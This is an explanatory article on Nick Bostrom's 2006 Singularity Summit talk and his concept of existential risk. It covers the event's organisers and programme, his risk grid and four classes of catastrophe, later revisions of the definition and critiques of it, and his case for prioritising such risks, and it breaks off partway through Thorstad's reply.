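# Nick Bostrom's 2006 Singularity Summit talk and his framing of existential risk

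## The 2006 Summit and Bostrom's place on its programme

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who became known for his work on existential risk, the risk of an outcome that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. On 13 May 2006 he spoke at the first Singularity Summit, a one-day public conference at Stanford University on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. The Summit became annual and ran until 2012. Bostrom's talk was mainly about existential risk in general, with AI as one of many sources.

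The organisers defined their terms in the printed programme, and an attendee copied the passage into Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006). The singularity was a supposed "event horizon" in the development of technology, beyond which present ways of forecasting the future would be unreliable. The image comes from black holes, whose event horizon is the boundary from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. On this hypothesis, the future would become unpredictable because of superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the most able people in almost every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. AI was one possible form of superintelligence. *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, an event listing posted by michaelroyames (2006), includes another route to the singularity, the enhancement of human intelligence.

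The definition of superintelligence probably draws on Bostrom's. Marketing AI Institute quotes his version, an intelligence "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", followed by the same three examples.

Other people used "singularity" differently in the weeks around the event. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the keynote speaker, described it as a period of technological change so fast and so deep that it would irreversibly transform human life. His description appeared in the organisers' press release, which Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, forwarded to a mailing list a month beforehand. The San Francisco Chronicle's preview, the opening of which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, gave a third definition, the point at which an artificial intelligence can rapidly improve its own programming and becomes too powerful to predict.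 What Kurzweil described and what the Chronicle described could each happen without the other. Technology could speed up for decades without any machine rewriting itself, and one self-improving program could upset every forecast while the rest of technology advanced slowly.

Some of the forecasts included dates. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, holding a written conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's, and that by the 2040s civilisation would be "billions of times more intelligent". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had written in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years.

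### Organisers and programme

Accounts differ on whose event it was. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page names the founders as Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In April 2006 the Institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson, replied to a longevity blog that had called the Institute the principal driving force behind the Summit. His reply, which appears in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, said that the description was "partially accurate", but that this was a Stanford event, which the university's Symbolic Systems Program was organising and the Institute was co-sponsoring. Kurzweil's publicist, however, credited Emerson and Kurzweil with leading the effort together. The Institute seems to have done much of the work, with Stanford providing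 its name and a hall.

The Symbolic Systems Program teaches undergraduates and master's students about the relationships between people and computers. The Institute's co-sponsors were Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital Management, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, the design studio MINE, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics and a student group, the Stanford Transhumanist Association.

The Singularity Institute was a small nonprofit in Palo Alto. In the press release it described its work as advancing three research fields: beneficial AI, the singularity and "global catastrophic risks associated with anticipated technologies". Its main goal was to create beneficial AI. In the comments on Fight Aging!, however, a reader named Kip Werking quoted the Institute's website, which gave its purpose as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", and asked why anyone would hasten an event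 that might well be a disaster. Emerson answered that parts of the site were four or five years out of date, and that the purpose was to find out whether Friendly AI (the Institute's name for AI designed to be reliably beneficial to people) was viable, and to build it if so. He was not confident that things would turn out well. He also complained that too few exceptional people were studying "Friendly AI and existential risks", a concern that made Bostrom an obvious person to invite.

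Admission was free. Stanford Memorial Auditorium had room for about 1,800 people, and Kurzweil's publicist reported, in a post quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, that more than 1,800 seats were full and another 1,000 people were on the waiting list. A publicist has reasons to overstate attendance, but a comment under michaelroyames's listing gives some support for the waiting list, reporting that the organisers had just offered seats to the first 200 people on it to reply. MIRI gives a typical attendance of over 800 for the series as a whole.

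The best guide to the order of the talks is the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, an index of the Summits from 2006 to 2011 that, according to Hertling, the Singularity Institute itself posted. After an introduction by Emerson, Thiel and Todd Davies of the Symbolic Systems Program, the talks ran as follows.

| | Speaker | Position or reputation in 2006 | Talk |
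|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ray Kurzweil | Inventor, author of *The Singularity Is Near* | The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff? |
| 2 | Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive scientist, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario |
| 3 | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher | Artificial Intelligence and existential risks |
| 4 | Sebastian Thrun | Director of Stanford's AI laboratory | Toward human-level intelligence in autonomous cars |
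| 5 | Cory Doctorow | Science-fiction novelist | Singularity or Dark Age? |
| 6 | K. Eric Drexler | Nanotechnology pioneer | Productive Nanosystems |
| 7 | Max More | Futurist | Cognitive and Emotional Singularities |
| 8 | Christine Peterson | Nanotechnology pioneer | Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity |
| 9 | John Smart | President of the Acceleration Studies Foundation | Searching for the Big Picture |
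| 10 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow at the Singularity Institute | The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion |
| 11 | Bill McKibben | Author, due to speak from Maine by life-size 3D video link | Being good enough |

Kurzweil then spoke again. The "takeoff" in his title is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, called hard if it is very rapid and soft if it is gradual. Science and Reason also lists Hofstadter second, which is some evidence that the index follows the order in which the talks were given. If it does, Bostrom spoke third, after the keynote speaker and Hofstadter, a Pulitzer Prize winner.

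In the press release, the organisers gave each of nine speakers a question. Bostrom's was whether superintelligence would "help us reduce or eliminate existential risks", such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. In the published transcript, IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he names badly programmed superintelligence as one of the ways humanity might die out, and he recommends research on Friendly AI among other precautions. He does not take up the organisers' question or discuss whether a superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology.

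### Bostrom in 2006

The press release introduced him only as "philosopher Nick Bostrom". In *The Singularity Summit*, nemorathwald (2006), a blogger excited about the line-up, identified him as director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom had founded the institute six months earlier, in November 2005, within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and the James Martin 21st Century School, to study large questions about humanity's prospects. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Final Report* gives its initial term as three years, but it lasted more than eighteen, until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed the closure on growing administrative difficulties within the Faculty of Philosophy.

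Bostrom already had ties to the circle behind the Summit. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities. The Stanford student group that co-sponsored the Summit was a chapter of the association. In 2004 he and James Hughes had founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which later published the transcript of his talk. The programme notes for an interview with him on the podcast The Future And You (2008) list both foundings.

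Bostrom (2006) had already defined existential risk for general readers four months before the summit, in the World Economic Forum's annual magazine *Global Agenda*, and he used almost the same words at Stanford.

### How often he appeared

As far as the published lists show, Bostrom gave only one Singularity Summit talk, in 2006. Neither the index for 2006 to 2011 nor MIRI's page of recordings, which extends to the final Summit in 2012, lists another. On that page, MIRI includes "philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom" near the top of its notable past speakers, but this doesn't imply a regular role, since Chalmers also has only one talk there, from 2009.

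Bostrom may well have also been on one or both of the 2006 panels. MIRI's page has two recordings from that year titled "Panel Discussion and Q&A", but it does not name the participants. During his talk Bostrom mentioned "some of the people on the panel here", so at least some of the other speakers were apparently sitting together, but he did not say whether he was one of the panelists. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson was on the advance list of speakers but has no talk of his own in either set of recordings, which would make sense if he came only for a panel. For later years, MIRI names the participants in every panel except a 2009 session on the future of scientific method. Bostrom is not among those named, and he is not on the 2009 speaker list.

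MIRI's page has no interview with Bostrom, but one could still exist. An Institute staff member wrote under the index that he was uploading "the interviews", but did not name the interviewees.

### The transcript and the recordings

Nearly everything quotable from the talk comes from a text produced by a group called the People Database Project, which IEET put online on 8 September 2007. The introduction gives the wrong title, "Longevity Escape Velocity and the Singularity", which belongs to Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who works on defeating ageing. This is almost certainly a copying error, because on the same day IEET published *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), which has the same introductory sentence except for the speaker's name.

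The introduction to that second post also places de Grey's remarks at the 2006 Summit, yet he is on none of the speaker lists for that year. His remarks read more like a promotional interview than a conference talk. He begins by giving his name and explaining why he advises the Singularity Institute, then moves from topic to topic as if answering questions. IEET's introductions are therefore poor evidence of what anyone said at the Summit. The evidence for Bostrom's talk does not depend on them, because the index and MIRI's page both list him as speaking there in 2006 on this subject, and he gives a fitting title in his first sentence.

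The talk's title appears in two word orders. Bostrom announced it as "Existential Risks and Artificial Intelligence", and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Invited Keynote* (2015), a one-line entry on his institute's website, uses the same order. The index, MIRI's page and the heading above the transcript put artificial intelligence first. Bostrom's order suits the talk better, since he went on to say that it would be mainly about existential risks.

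The website entry also calls the talk a keynote. Bostrom's institute posted the entry nine and a half years after the event, and nothing from 2006 supports the label. The press release and the event listing both use that word only for Kurzweil. "Invited talk" would be a safer description.

The transcript is good enough for following Bostrom's argument, but its exact wording is unreliable. After dismissing natural hazards such as meteors because humanity has survived them for a very long time, he turns to "The non-anthropogenic risks, on the other hand, resulting from human activity". Risks that result from human activity are anthropogenic, so the "non-" is a mistake, his or the typist's, and quoting the sentence uncorrected would reverse his meaning. Later, on international government, he says that many of the things on his list have good effects and "could help produce risks overall", where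 "reduce" makes far better sense.

The slides are a further difficulty, because Bostrom said he had quite a few and the transcript has places for only two images. His examples of each kind of disaster run together in long paragraphs, so it is often unclear whether a phrase was on the screen or only spoken. The definition of existential risk is the safest passage because, unlike his asides, it can be checked against the *Global Agenda* article.

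The recording would be a better check. In May 2007, Doctorow announced on Boing Boing (2007) that the Singularity Institute had put full video and audio of the Summit online, and IEET's introduction also mentions both. Volunteers were still transcribing Summit videos for the Institute in late 2011, and one of them wrote under the index that they had condensed "the Bostrom video" to about a third of its spoken length. MIRI's page has an mp3 of Bostrom's talk but no video or transcript, not even the condensed one. It is uncertain whether a copy of the video survives elsewhere.

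## What Bostrom counted as an existential risk

Bostrom opened his talk with a diagram meant to cover every kind of risk, from a stolen car to the end of civilisation. According to the transcript on IEET's website, he gave a risk three dimensions: scope (how many people it affects), intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and probability (how likely it is, given all the available information). The diagram plotted only scope and intensity.

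### The risk grid

Bostrom classed the intensity of a loss as imperceptible, endurable or terminal. Hardly anyone would notice an imperceptible loss. An endurable loss does real harm, but people can recover and still have good lives. A terminal loss kills people or does permanent harm that ruins their chance of a good life, such as brain damage or lifelong imprisonment. Scope ranged from a single person to all future generations.

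The table below shows where Bostrom's examples fit. He gave no local examples, so those come from his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which introduced the concept. The fatal car crash also comes from that paper.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgenerational | Loss of one beetle species | | Existential risks |
| Global | | Thinning of the ozone layer | Ageing |
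| Local | | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

The beetle is in the top row because its loss is permanent, and in the left-hand column because nobody would notice. Ageing is global and terminal because it will kill everyone now alive unless someone finds a way to stop it. But it is one box below an existential risk, because humanity will carry on even if this generation fails to stop ageing, and a later one may still succeed.

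The 2002 grid had six boxes, with three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of intensity (endurable and terminal). Existential risks were the global, terminal ones. Bostrom wrote that a global risk affects humankind "and our successors", but the grid had no way to separate a disaster for everyone alive from a disaster for everyone who will ever live, so ageing could easily have ended up in the same box as extinction. The transgenerational level, added later, separates them. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, argues that ageing prompted the change, and dates it to between 2002 and 2008. Bostrom was already using the larger grid in his May 2006 talk, which narrows the range to between 2002 and 2006.

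Even so, whether ageing counts as an existential risk depends on a value judgement that Bostrom left open. In a note to the 2002 paper, he conceded that if a good future has to include many of the people alive today, then the world's 150,000 deaths a day are part of an existential disaster already under way.

The larger grid also has a flaw. Torres (2015) points out in *A New Typology of Risks* that the first three levels of scope are about space and the fourth is about time. The grid has no box for a survivable mutation that a person passes on to all their descendants, which affects one person now and many later. Torres would split scope into two axes, one for how many people a risk affects at any one time and one for how long the effects last. This is tidier, but ageing would still not count as an existential risk.

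Bostrom called the four boxes in the top right-hand corner "global catastrophic risk". These are presumably the endurable and terminal boxes of the top two rows, which would make existential risks the extreme case of a larger group. He had used the term differently in his *Global Agenda* article, *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006), where a global catastrophic risk could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people but fell far short of ending the human race, and so did not overlap with existential risks. A Future of Humanity Institute web page gives rough thresholds, with 10,000 deaths too few to qualify and 10 million enough.

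Probability, which is not shown in the diagram, also affects what counts as an existential risk. Bostrom used the word to mean the best estimate people can make at the time. His 2002 example was the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but he still counted the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure of that beforehand.

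### The two halves of the definition

Both the talk and the 2002 paper define an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The first half is about the extinction of intelligent life from Earth, not of *Homo sapiens* specifically. If people gradually evolved or engineered themselves into another species, such life would still exist, and nothing would necessarily have gone wrong.

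The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but lose most of what they could have achieved. The loss must be permanent, which is why in 2002 Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as an endurable risk. The loss must also be drastic, so the beetle example does not qualify.

As for "potential", Bostrom's talk called the flourishing state that civilisation might one day reach "post-humanity", a word he said he used "just to have a label for it". His 2002 paper was more specific and less neutral, describing posthumanity as a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater physical and intellectual capacities and much longer lives.

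### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom then sorted existential risks into four classes according to how far humanity gets before things go wrong. He took the names partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and partly from the title of philosopher John Earman's book on general relativity.

In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. Bostrom's examples included nanotechnological weapons, badly programmed superintelligence, nuclear war, engineered and natural pandemics, runaway global warming, asteroids, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might unknowingly be living. He admitted that the list was somewhat arbitrary and didn't rank present dangers, since some, such as nanotechnological weapons, did not yet exist. It was also more inclusive than the list in his 2002 paper. His 2006 slides included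 supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, which he had left out of the paper's list as too unlikely to end human life.

In a crunch, human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity. Civilisation might exhaust its resources, or a misguided world government might stop technological progress. Bostrom also listed "dysgenic pressures", or evolutionary selection against valuable traits. In 2002 he had discussed the idea that less intellectually able people might have more children, but he thought natural human evolution was much too slow for this to matter before other developments overtook it.

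A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One of Bostrom's examples was an "upload", a human mind copied onto a computer, that repeatedly improves itself until it can take over the world. Some small part of humanity would survive in the upload, but he said "it should have been all of us rather than just one".

In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses what made it valuable. People able to redesign themselves might take a series of attractive steps towards an end they would have rejected had they foreseen it. The 2002 paper also describes a route through competition. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, and those that spent nothing on play or other unproductive pleasures would outcompete the rest. Bostrom's second whimper was destruction by an extraterrestrial civilisation,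 perhaps a billion years from now.

### A world government and a 99% disaster

By Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if a stable world government permanently halted technological development, even if nobody died and most people were content. It would be a crunch, because humanity would never reach posthumanity. If the government already had posthuman technology but allowed only a small part of its benefits, the catastrophe would be a shriek.

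In *The Future of Humanity*, a chapter for a companion to the philosophy of technology, Bostrom (2009) explains why such a government might last. In the past, when one country stopped growing, others kept growing and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. A single world order would have no outside competitor, and new surveillance technology might protect it from revolt. He also thought such an order could prevent wars and arms races. In 2002 he had suggested that only a single authority might be able to stop the competitive kind of whimper, for example by taxing those who never spend anything on pleasure, but such an authority could also cause a crunch. In the talk he said that listing world government as a risk did not commit anyone to opposing international governance.

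A disaster that kills 99% of people may not be existential. The world had more than six billion people in 2006, so over 60 million would have survived. That is about twelve times the population of 10,000 years ago, which Bostrom puts at about five million in a longer 2009 paper, also called *The Future of Humanity*. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation, humanity would not have lost its potential permanently. On the 2006 grid, this disaster seems to belong in the same box as ageing, because it is terminal for nearly everyone alive but not for later generations. The 2002 grid would have classed it as "endurable".

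If the survivors never recovered, the same disaster would be a crunch. In 2002 Bostrom was unsure they would recover, because industrial society may already have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, although surviving technical knowledge would help. By 2013 he expected survivors to rebuild civilisation eventually, and wanted anyone who predicted a permanent collapse to explain what would prevent rebuilding. The classification therefore depends on forecasting centuries of reconstruction, and such forecasts are unreliable. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that nobody understands societies well enough to separate existential catastrophes neatly from other global ones.

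### The 2013 revision

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens "premature extinction" or the permanent and drastic destruction of life's "potential for desirable future development".

The word "premature" excludes the eventual end of intelligent life, which will almost certainly come some day, if only because the universe runs down. Bostrom had already said in 2002 that such an ending should not count, but his definition at the time did not exclude it. The word "desirable" makes explicit that the potential to be protected is potential for good, since a civilisation also has the potential to do terrible things.

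He also relabelled the grid. "Terminal" became "crushing", a better word for a category that had always included survivable harms. A new top level, "pan-generational", covers all or almost all future generations, while "trans-generational" now means many of them. This puts a disaster whose effects fade after several centuries in a different row from one whose effects never end.

The four classes changed more than their names.

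| 2002 and 2006 | 2013 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Human extinction | Extinction no longer has to be sudden |
| Crunches | Permanent stagnation | Includes collapse without recovery, endless cycles of collapse, and a lasting plateau |
| Shrieks | Flawed realization | Includes good states that are bound to decay |
| Whimpers | Subsequent ruination | Covers only ruin that follows a sound start |

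The old scheme had no place for a slow extinction before posthumanity, because it was too gradual for a bang and a crunch requires human life to continue. The new scheme includes it in the first class. Hostile aliens stayed in the last class, subsequent ruination, but the whimper caused by competition moved to flawed realization, on the grounds that a civilisation that starts out divided into rival factions is flawed from the beginning. This move makes the scheme more useful in practice, because Bostrom thought people today could do nothing about subsequent ruination except give their descendants a good start.

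Bostrom now defined all four classes in terms of "technological maturity" instead of posthumanity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. It need not use every technology it has, and its members need not be enhanced. Bostrom could therefore describe extinction and stagnation without judging what is good, though he acknowledged that the other two classes still required such a judgement.

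### The dispute over "potential"

Critics reply that the value judgement was always there. For transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, fulfilling our potential has something to do with becoming posthuman. Torres observes that an anarcho-primitivist might say humanity will fulfil its potential by returning to hunting and gathering, and that no facts could settle the disagreement.

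Torres also gives an example of a disaster that the definition seems to miss. A religious extremist's uploaded mind copies itself, and the copies become superintelligent, exterminate humanity, colonise space and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth survives and, by a transhumanist measure, fulfils its potential, so the definition does not count this as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom could answer that a future built on one fanatic's values is a shriek, but he would then have to say which values a good future needs. Torres would define the threatened group as the present population or any future population "that we care about", which at least makes the value judgement explicit.

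Cremer and Kemp take the objection further. They argue that the definition rests on transhumanism, on total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being) and on strong longtermism, which gives overriding weight to the distant future. Few people hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men. Their best example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme puts that world in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

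Bostrom had argued in reply in 2013 that people may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so the sensible course is to keep humanity's options open and improve its ability to choose among them. An existential catastrophe closes those options. On this view, nobody has to agree now on what the best future looks like. He also pointed out that some cases are uncontroversial, such as a small, miserable population living in a wrecked ecosystem with great technology that it does not use.

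This is a good answer where a dictatorship makes change impossible, but a weaker one for the billion-year example. Suppose each generation is free to resume technological development and decides not to. No one has closed any options, yet under Bostrom's 2013 scheme the result is still permanent stagnation, because humanity never reaches technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp add that keeping options open cannot be neutral either, since people have to decide which options are worth keeping. They credit Bostrom for stating his transhumanist values openly, which they think is better than hiding them behind abstract wording.

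They propose studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that a definition limited to extinction would leave out, for example, a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a permanent totalitarian regime. Even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad have reason to want a word for these.

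Greaves would keep the broad concept but replace "potential" with expected value, the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and added up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential risk and existential hope*, had proposed a definition of this kind. Greaves uses the example of a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the dictatorship has hardly reduced it, because a free future remains possible. Expected value gives a more sensible answer. If a free future is worth 100, life under the dictatorship 5 and extinction 0, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95, a loss about 94% as large as the loss from extinction. Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if this fraction is large, but doesn't specify how large. The method also relaxes Bostrom's requirement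 of permanence, which no real regime could be certain to meet. It doesn't settle the disagreement over values, because someone still has to decide how much each future is worth.

An essay on IEET's website criticizes Bostrom's concept from the opposite side, calling it "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he treats risk as a threat.

The 2013 definition is still in use, though not always in full. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of research on how humanity might die out, quotes it and notes that it covers irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios" as well as extinction. The review then considers only scenarios related to extinction and uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably.

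## Bostrom's argument for putting existential risks first

An existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defined it, would be about the worst thing that could happen. That alone is no reason to work on preventing one, since it might be extremely unlikely, or nobody might be able to change its chances. His talk therefore also argued that existential risks deserve priority. He did not set the argument out in steps, but it comes to four premises:

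1. The risk of an existential catastrophe is substantial.
2. Most of the risk comes from human activity.
3. People neglect the risk.
4. Reducing the risk even slightly is worth more than almost anything else people could do.

### How large the risk is

Bostrom cited four opinions on existential risk, according to IEET's transcript. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk at 30% over the next 500 years, and the astronomer Martin Rees at 50% over the next 100. The legal scholar Richard Posner had called it significant without giving a number. Bostrom's own figure was 25%.

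Leslie estimated the chance that humanity dies out, whereas Rees estimated the chance that our present civilisation will survive the century, and a civilisation can collapse without any permanent loss of potential. Leslie's 30%, spread evenly over five centuries, is about 7% per century, a seventh of Rees's figure. Leslie also relied partly on the Doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random sample from all the people who will ever live. On that assumption, we would be unlikely to live this early in history if a great many people were still to come, so there probably won't be many. Bostrom had already argued that it was a mistake to apply this reasoning to our actual situation, so he had grounds to discount Leslie's estimate when he cited it.

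Bostrom stated his own estimate differently each time. In the 2002 paper, he wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability below 25% and that the best estimate might be considerably higher, but he gave no time limit. In the talk, he gave the figure as simply "25%", again with no time limit. In his 2009 companion chapter, he described the 2002 estimate as applying to this century. That is a much stronger claim, because a 25% chance of disaster over the next million years would mean a tiny risk in any one century.

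Bostrom warned the audience that all these numbers were very subjective and "grabbed from a hat, to some extent". He also pointed out that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. Even so, he was impressed that everyone who had studied the question agreed. He shouldn't have been, given his point about who writes these books, because four authors who took up the subject out of worry can't tell us what an unworried author would have concluded.

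Later estimates are in the same range. By 2013 Bostrom was describing an estimate of 10–20% for this century as "fairly typical". The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, cites Toby Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100 and a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100 among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. People who write books or attend conferences on these risks are not a random sample.

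Bostrom said that even if the risk were only 1% or 2%, it would still deserve concern because the consequences would be so enormous. The exact figure therefore matters less, but the argument then depends mostly on the fourth premise.

### Natural and human causes

Humanity has survived earthquakes, meteors and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. Bostrom inferred from this that they probably won't wipe us out in the next hundred years.

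The arithmetic supports his argument. If natural hazards had a 0.1% chance of ending the species in any given century, our chance of surviving 2,000 centuries, a cautious figure for the age of *Homo sapiens*, would be 0.999^2000, or 13.5%. At a risk of 0.5% per century, it would be only about 0.004%. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against a natural risk of 0.5% per century, but weak evidence against 0.1%.

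Bostrom himself had raised an objection to this kind of inference in 2002, which is that only survivors can look back on their record. If a million planets each had a species that ran a 0.5% risk of extinction per century, about 44 of those species would last 200,000 years. On all 44 planets, somebody could point to a long, unbroken history and wrongly conclude that nature was safe. Bostrom left open in 2002 whether our record proves anything, and in the talk he skipped the problem, "without going into details".

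But he had just published a way around it for one kind of disaster. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if planet-destroying events were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours. Because the Earth formed relatively late, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that such events occur at a rate of at most one per billion years. The physicist Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that the first step does not follow from their assumptions, but he withdrew the paper two days after posting it.

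This is the "very reassuring" result on physics disasters that Bostrom mentioned at Stanford. It supports his general point about natural hazards less strongly, because Tegmark and Bostrom state that the bound applies only to disasters that permanently sterilise a planet. It would not cover an asteroid impact that killed every human but spared the bacteria.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) later filled this gap in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They estimated how high the natural extinction rate could be before 200,000 years of human survival became improbable. If the rate were above 1 in 14,000 per year, a species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. If it were above 1 in 87,000, the chance would be less than one in ten. These limits are about 0.7% and 0.1% per century.

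Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether survivorship bias could have misled them. Suppose species typically die out after 1,000 years but need a million years to develop science. The few that study their own past will be those that developed science unusually fast, and they will look back on about 1,000 years, not 200,000. A long record is therefore evidence of low risk, even though only survivors can examine it. When a single chance event leads to science, the bias weakens the limits by less than a factor of two. The method fails if science always takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, because every observer would then have a long record whatever the risk. The researchers find this implausible because chance plays some part in almost all biological and cultural change.

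None of this shows that human activity is dangerous. Bostrom thought it was because people are doing many things they have never done before, and will do more of them. The long record isn't evidence that nuclear weapons are safe, since they had existed for only 61 years when he spoke, but that doesn't tell us how dangerous they are. The second premise therefore depends on the first. If the total risk this century is 25% and nature contributes at most 0.7 percentage points, human activity accounts for more than 97% of the risk. If the total is 1%, nature could account for most of it. The boundary between natural and human-caused risk is also blurred, since a natural disease spreads much further in a world with air travel.

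Bostrom thought it was both good and bad news that the risk comes from humans, because people can in principle change what they do, but in practice this is often extremely difficult.

### Neglect

If hardly anyone is working on a problem, one more person can make a bigger difference. Neglect also matters to Bostrom's case because it could explain why most people were not worried, even if the risks were real.

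Bostrom's main evidence that existential risk was neglected was how little had been written about it. He said that four books for general readers were more or less everything humanity had written about its own survival, though he admitted to exaggerating slightly. He had actually named three books and his own paper, and he described them correctly in 2009. A bigger problem is that he counted only works about existential risk as a category. In 2002 he had acknowledged a "vast literature" on preventing nuclear war, which was on his list of risks. People had neglected the general question and technologies that did not yet exist.

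To explain the neglect of existential risks, Bostrom cited scope neglect, the tendency to value preventing a harm almost equally whether it is small or very large. In the experiment he described, people said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds, and the difference was not statistically significant.

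The study, by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, appears in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (2010), essentially a reprint of a 1992 monograph. It tested a survey method in which economists ask people what they would pay to protect wildlife they will never see or use. After an oil spill, the answers can help set the damages. The researchers gave shoppers at two malls one of three versions of a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl, which put the number of birds at 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Each shopper saw only one number, and people have little idea whether 20,000 dead ducks is a lot.

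The results can therefore mean that people don't care about scale, or that this kind of survey doesn't measure what they care about. The questions also concerned a temporary loss from a bird population, which is very different from the extinction of a species, let alone ours. Bostrom claimed only that it was hard not to see an analogy. The neglect of existential risks has other explanations, and he had given a good one in 2002. A safer world benefits everybody, including future generations who can't contribute, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others.

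Twenty years later, the premise no longer fits AI very well. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, begins by answering a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a global ban on advanced AI. On his website, Bostrom says there is now "some sense of alarm" and much broader support for the kind of work his Oxford institute did.

### The value of a small reduction

Towards the end of the talk, Bostrom told any philanthropists in the audience that if they had "some sort of utilitarian perspective", reducing existential risk "even by the tiniest, tiniest amount" was arguably more valuable than anything else they could do. He gave no calculation, but he had published one in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

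That paper starts from the number of people the universe could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it therefore means the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. The supercluster could hold vastly more people if their minds were simulated on computers.

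Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority over developing technology as fast as possible, even though this argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people's actions now are unlikely to speed up or delay settlement by more than a few decades, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose the entire future. One percentage point of a billion years is 10 million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of that length to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

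The argument does not require strict utilitarianism. It also works for someone who values friendship, beauty or noble character instead of happiness, as long as they think that more such lives are better and that the value of these lives does not shrink much because they are far in the future. In 2002 Bostrom had proposed a more modest rule, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. He described it as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims. On his website he rejects the idea that he is a "consequentialist fanatic" who would support any policy said to reduce existential risk.

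### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad accepts the utilitarian framework but argues that it still doesn't follow that existential risks should come first. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century and each century of human life has value v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, this equals the value of only four centuries, because humanity would probably not last long.

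Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all later centuries, or v/r in total. The expected gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on r.

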